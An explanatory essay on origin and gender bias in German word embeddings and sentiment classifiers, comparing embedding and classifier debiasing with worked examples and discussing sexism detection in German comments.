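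The systems were trained on Amazon reviews and scored sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The measure of bias was the average difference in score over thousands of pairs. A difference of 0.12, for example, is like taking one point off 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority group, or changing 3 of them from the best score to the worst. Racial bias was much more common than gender bias. Models trained on many languages were usually more biased than models trained on one, mostly because of the multilingual text in their initial training.

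This supports the 2020 study's concern about origin, with a stronger kind of test and newer models. But it doesn't directly repeat the German name test, because the German part used words for groups, such as Turk, Arab and Muslim, and only the Spanish part used immigrants' first names. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez also cite earlier work in which sentiment models that started from a pretrained model in one language were less biased than models trained without one. Reusing what another model has learned can evidently reduce bias as well as spread it. German research has moved on to large language models. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the 2020 study but is about gender, not origin.

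*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) tested widely used classifiers on real tweets, edited slightly so that the same tweet referred to people or things from different countries. These edits changed hate speech detection by up to 23% and predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%. The classifiers tended to favor countries according to the language spoken there.

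Barriere and Cifuentes also looked at perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. A name that was rare in the training data tends to raise it. Their results suggest that the training data had a larger influence on names from English-speaking countries. Another possible explanation for name effects, then, is that a classifier scores a name lower because it was rare in the training data, even if that data contained nothing hostile about people with the name.

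Something similar could have happened with the German embeddings. Turkish and Arabic names are probably rarer than German ones in German text, and a word's frequency can affect its vector. If the negative words on the training list were also rarer than the positive ones, the classifier could have learned to treat signs of rarity as negative sentiment. Turkish and Arabic names would then score lower even if the text contained no prejudice. Experts chose the names for the German lists described in *Bias at a Second Glance* by looking up popular names in census data, but a name that is common in Turkey can still be rare in German Wikipedia.

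Famous people also complicate the interpretation of scores for names. In posts about German politics, "Recep" will often mean Erdoğan and "Wladimir" Putin. A static embedding combines every use of a name into one vector, so a low score may partly reflect opinions about one politician.

Separate scores for each of the nine groups would help to choose between these explanations. If French and American names scored nearly as high as German ones while Turkish and Arabic names scored far lower, prejudice would be the more likely cause. Similar scores for all eight foreign groups would suggest unfamiliarity. Comparing rare German names with equally rare Turkish ones would also help, because rarity should lower both sets of scores equally, while prejudice against Turks should lower only the Turkish scores.

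## Removing the bias, and using it to detect sexist comments

Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors tried to remove the bias from their sentiment classifier in two ways, by changing the word vectors and by changing the classifier. Both reduced the bias in the output, but changing the classifier worked far better. They called it "a much better and safer methodology to follow" (quoted in Colyer). In the abstract, they call debiasing the embeddings, the usual approach at the time, "insufficient".

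### How the two corrections work

Both corrections use a sentiment direction, which comes from subtracting the vector of a negative word from that of a positive one, such as "good" minus "bad". The embedding correction is Bolukbasi's procedure with sentiment in place of gender. It takes each word that ought to be neutral, such as a first name, and removes the part of its vector that lies along the sentiment direction:

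corrected v = v − (v · s) s

Here v is the word's vector and s is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1. The corrected vector is at right angles to s, so it leans toward neither "good" nor "bad".

An invented example in two dimensions shows why this may not be enough. The sentiment direction is (1, 0), the classifier's weights are (1, 0.5) and its constant is zero. A name at (−0.4, −0.8) scores 1 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.8. The correction moves the name to (0, −0.8), which scores −0.4. Half of the negative score remains because the classifier also uses the second coordinate.

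A classifier could learn to do this if many negative words in its training list were about crime. The second number might then reflect how often a word appears in crime reports, and a name that often appears there would score badly even after the correction. Retraining the classifier wouldn't help, because it learns from positive and negative words and the correction changes only the neutral ones, so it would learn the same weights.

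The classifier correction adjusts the boundary between positive and negative, which for a linear support vector machine is the flat surface where the score is zero. Colyer writes that the study made this surface orthogonal to the sentiment direction. The weights form a vector at right angles to the surface, so they must then point along the sentiment direction. In the example, the weights become (1, 0), and the original name scores −0.4.

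Making the weights orthogonal to the sentiment direction instead would change them to (0, 0.5), and the classifier would no longer distinguish "good" from "bad". A sentiment classifier has to make that distinction, so Colyer's wording is probably right.

On this reading, each correction removes a different part of the score. The embedding correction removes whatever comes from the sentiment direction, but only for words on the list of neutral words. The classifier correction removes whatever comes from all other directions, and it does so for every word. Suppose that (−0.4, −0.8) is the average vector of Turkish names and (0.2, 0) the average vector of German names:

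| Correction | German names | Turkish names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Embeddings only | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Classifier only | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, correcting the embeddings works slightly better. If the original weights were (1, 1), the remaining gap would be 0.8 after correcting the embeddings and 0.6 after correcting the classifier. Which correction works better therefore depends on how much the classifier relies on directions other than sentiment. The study's result suggests that its classifier relied on them heavily. "Bias in word embeddings" gives the same explanation, that the classifier "learns further associations between the vectors".

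The example also shows a limit of the classifier correction. A name close to negative words still scores below zero because its position along the sentiment direction hasn't changed. That closeness is the prejudice the study had originally measured in the embeddings.

Removing the bias may also reduce accuracy, since the other directions can carry useful information. Suppose a positive word is at (0.2, 0.9) and a negative word is at (0.1, −0.9). With the weights (1, 0.5), they score 0.65 and −0.35, so the classifier gets both right. With the weights (1, 0), they score 0.2 and 0.1, so it wrongly classifies the negative word as positive. Colyer ranks the two corrections by how much bias remained but doesn't give the accuracy of either, so "much better" refers only to bias.

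### Is it a mistake to correct the embeddings?

Other research supports the claim that the usual embedding correction leaves bias behind. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that they could still recover the gender associations of supposedly neutral words from English embeddings debiased with methods including Bolukbasi's. After debiasing, "nurse" may be equally close to "he" and "she", but it can still be close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser". A program can use these neighbors to predict which gender the word was associated with before.

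Part of the problem is that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured bias along the same direction that their method removes. The score afterward must therefore be zero, whatever bias remains elsewhere in the vector.

Recoverable bias doesn't have to affect a classifier, but it can. Prost and co-authors used a classifier to predict occupations from short biographies and found that debiased embeddings could make it more biased, because the standard debiasing method gave it a clearer signal of each person's gender.

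A simple example shows how this surprising result can happen. Suppose a biography contains "she", with a gender component of 1, and three ordinary words with components of −0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. The average is 0.05, so the person's gender hardly shows. Standard debiasing sets the components of the three ordinary words to zero but leaves "she" at 1, which raises the average to 0.25. In a biography with "he", the average would be −0.25, so the classifier can tell the two apart more easily than before.

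Prost and co-authors solved this by removing the gender component from words like "she" as well. The adjusted embeddings reduced the classifier's bias while its accuracy stayed high. Their paper supports the study's warning about the standard method, but it also presents an embedding correction that worked in a real classification task.

The choice of direction also matters when removing a specific piece of information, such as gender, from an embedding. A popular method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this many times. Each round risks removing other useful information. To minimize this damage, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the direction that runs from one group's average to the other's. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* showed that one such projection is enough to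 stop a linear classifier from separating the groups.

After the projection, the two groups have the same average, so no flat surface can have all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the opposite side. If one did, the averages would also be on opposite sides.

In the example with names, the difference between the German and Turkish averages is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Removing this direction from both averages leaves both at (0.128, −0.096). With the original weights, both score 0.08, so the gap is zero. It would be zero with any other weights too, because a linear classifier gives identical vectors identical scores. This does better than either of the study's corrections did alone, without changing the classifier.

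The study's negative result therefore applies to removing a sentiment direction from the vectors, and doesn't rule out other embedding corrections. Removing the direction between groups also has limits. It requires a list of names for each group, and one direction handles only two groups, so the study's nine groups would need up to eight directions. A classifier with a curved boundary may still separate groups whose averages coincide. Removing more directions would remove more of the bias, but each removal also changes the similarities between words unrelated to it.

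### What the classifier correction requires

Correcting the classifier requires access to its weights, which a customer who sends text to another company's sentiment service does not have. Correcting the embeddings has the practical advantage that their publisher can do it once for all users, whereas the classifier correction has to be repeated for every application.

The method also depends on a linear boundary. A neural network with several layers transforms the word vectors, and its boundary in the original embedding space is usually curved, so there is no single flat surface to rotate. A developer could still adjust the network's last layer, which is often linear, but that layer's inputs are no longer word vectors. The developer would have to estimate the sentiment direction again from the network's own output for positive and negative words.

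Finally, the developer must know which direction the classifier should use. For sentiment this is fairly easy, because "good" and "bad" define the task. A system that ranks job applicants has no such pair. A direction defined as the difference between people hired in the past and people turned down would include any prejudice in those decisions.

Correcting for known biases can also miss others. Researchers studying models that connect images with text have found that debiasing one concept can shift bias to concepts they had not considered. This problem applies to both kinds of correction, so a test on one linear classifier is not enough to justify the word "safer".

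There is a better case for mitigating bias in the application itself. Puttick and colleagues point to evidence that mitigating bias in embeddings or language models does not always reduce it in downstream tasks. *A World Full of Stereotypes* (2021), a paper on origin and gender bias in embeddings of several languages, cites the German study as showing that mitigation in the classifier was effective, but describes general measures against bias in applications as "still an unsolved problem". It recommends looking for solutions to specific types of bias, separately for each language or culture.

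### Using biased embeddings to detect sexism

Bias in a word embedding can help a classifier detect sexist comments. If the embedding places an insult close to words for women, the classifier can use that closeness as evidence that a comment containing both is sexist. Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors tested this idea on comments from the Facebook pages of German political parties. They built a dataset with equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist comments and trained neural networks to tell them apart.

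"Bias in word embeddings" uses two types of network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a comment word by word and retains information about earlier words. An attention-based network learns how much weight to give each word, so that an insult can count for more than an article or a preposition.

Each network started from one of four sets of word vectors: random numbers, the Wikipedia embeddings, the social media embeddings, or embeddings trained on sexist comments. The networks detected sexism better when the bias in their embeddings was more similar to the bias in the comments. An attention-based network that started with the embeddings trained on sexist comments had the highest accuracy, 92%.

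The study attributes this pattern to bias, but a network might do better simply because its embeddings cover the vocabulary of sexist comments. Embeddings trained on such comments also capture the slang, spelling and topics of the people who write them, all of which are rare in Wikipedia. One way to check would be to train embeddings on an equal amount of non-sexist text from the same Facebook pages. Another would be to remove the gender bias from the best embeddings and see whether accuracy falls.

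The comments used to train these embeddings may also have overlapped with those used to test the network. If so, the vectors already contained information about the sexist half of the test, which would have made the task easier.

The 92% result doesn't measure the original embeddings alone, because the network could change the word vectors during training. The test also included only comments in which every word had an embedding. This excludes comments with unusual misspellings, new insults or rare compounds, which German speakers can make up as they write. People who want to get past a filter often misspell words on purpose, so the excluded comments may be among the hardest to detect.

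The equal split between sexist and non-sexist comments matters most for practical use. Suppose the detector were right about 92% of the comments of each kind, and 50 of every 1,000 comments on a page were sexist. It would find 46 of the 50, but it would also flag 76 (8%) of the other 950. Only 46 of the 122 flagged comments (38%) would be sexist. Such a detector could help a moderator decide what to read first, but it would be a poor basis for deleting comments automatically.

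### A harder test with newspaper comments

*GermEval2024 Shared Task* (Gross, Petrak and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which research teams built systems to detect sexism and misogyny in about 8,000 German comments on online news, taken from an Austrian newspaper's forums. The underlying project aimed to support the newspaper's moderators.

The comments were probably harder to classify than many openly hostile posts. According to the *GerMS-AT Dataset* (2024) description from OFAI, the Austrian institute that released the data, only a small portion of the sexist remarks contain curse words or other blatantly offensive terms. Many are subtle, indirect or ambiguous. Word vectors are well suited to recognizing insults but help less with a sarcastic remark about a female politician in which every word is harmless.

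The annotators did not always agree on whether a comment was sexist, and the number of annotators varied by comment. If three out of five annotators consider a comment sexist, it counts as sexist under majority rule but not under a rule that requires everyone to agree. The same system can therefore get different scores on the same comments, depending on which rule is used to set the correct labels.

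A lower score in the competition wouldn't mean that a system was worse than the 2020 detector, because the two tests differ in the source of the comments, the kind of sexism, the labels and the selection of examples. High accuracy can also be misleading when the classes are unequal in size. If 10% of comments are sexist, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but it would score 50% on the study's balanced data. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same comments, including those with words that the older embeddings lack.

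The competition also shows how the technology has changed. *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments* (2024), by one of the participating teams, used two openly available models, one multilingual and one German, that produce one vector for a whole comment rather than one for each word. The team then trained traditional classifiers on these vectors, which is quick and takes little computing power. These models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so they don't need to leave out a comment because of one rare compound. Their vectors can still contain social bias.

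Colyer suggests that biased embeddings could also be used with models that generate text. A developer could have the model write a large body of text, train embeddings on it, measure their bias and use the result as a penalty in further training. Measuring bias this way requires only the model's output, but the penalty would reward a lower score even if little else about the model changed. Gonen and Goldberg's result suggests that the score can easily fall this way, because associations can survive a correction that brings the usual measure close to zero.

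### What the study asks of companies and researchers

Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors address their recommendations partly to companies, because many commercial products use word embeddings. They argue that reflecting on the problem is not enough, and that people also need "to develop frameworks of action for the just use of word embeddings". Their most specific technical advice is to correct the classifier, which puts much of the responsibility on whoever builds the final product. This is reasonable, since many developers download embeddings that someone else trained, and the publisher can't foresee every use.

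European law has similar implications. Puttick and colleagues explain that EU rules also prohibit indirect discrimination in all but exceptional cases. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage. These rules can apply to systems that infer a protected characteristic from other data. Deleting names from job applications, for example, may not be enough, because a language model can learn to predict an author's gender from a text that never mentions it. A company that follows the study's advice would therefore also have to compare its system's results for different groups.
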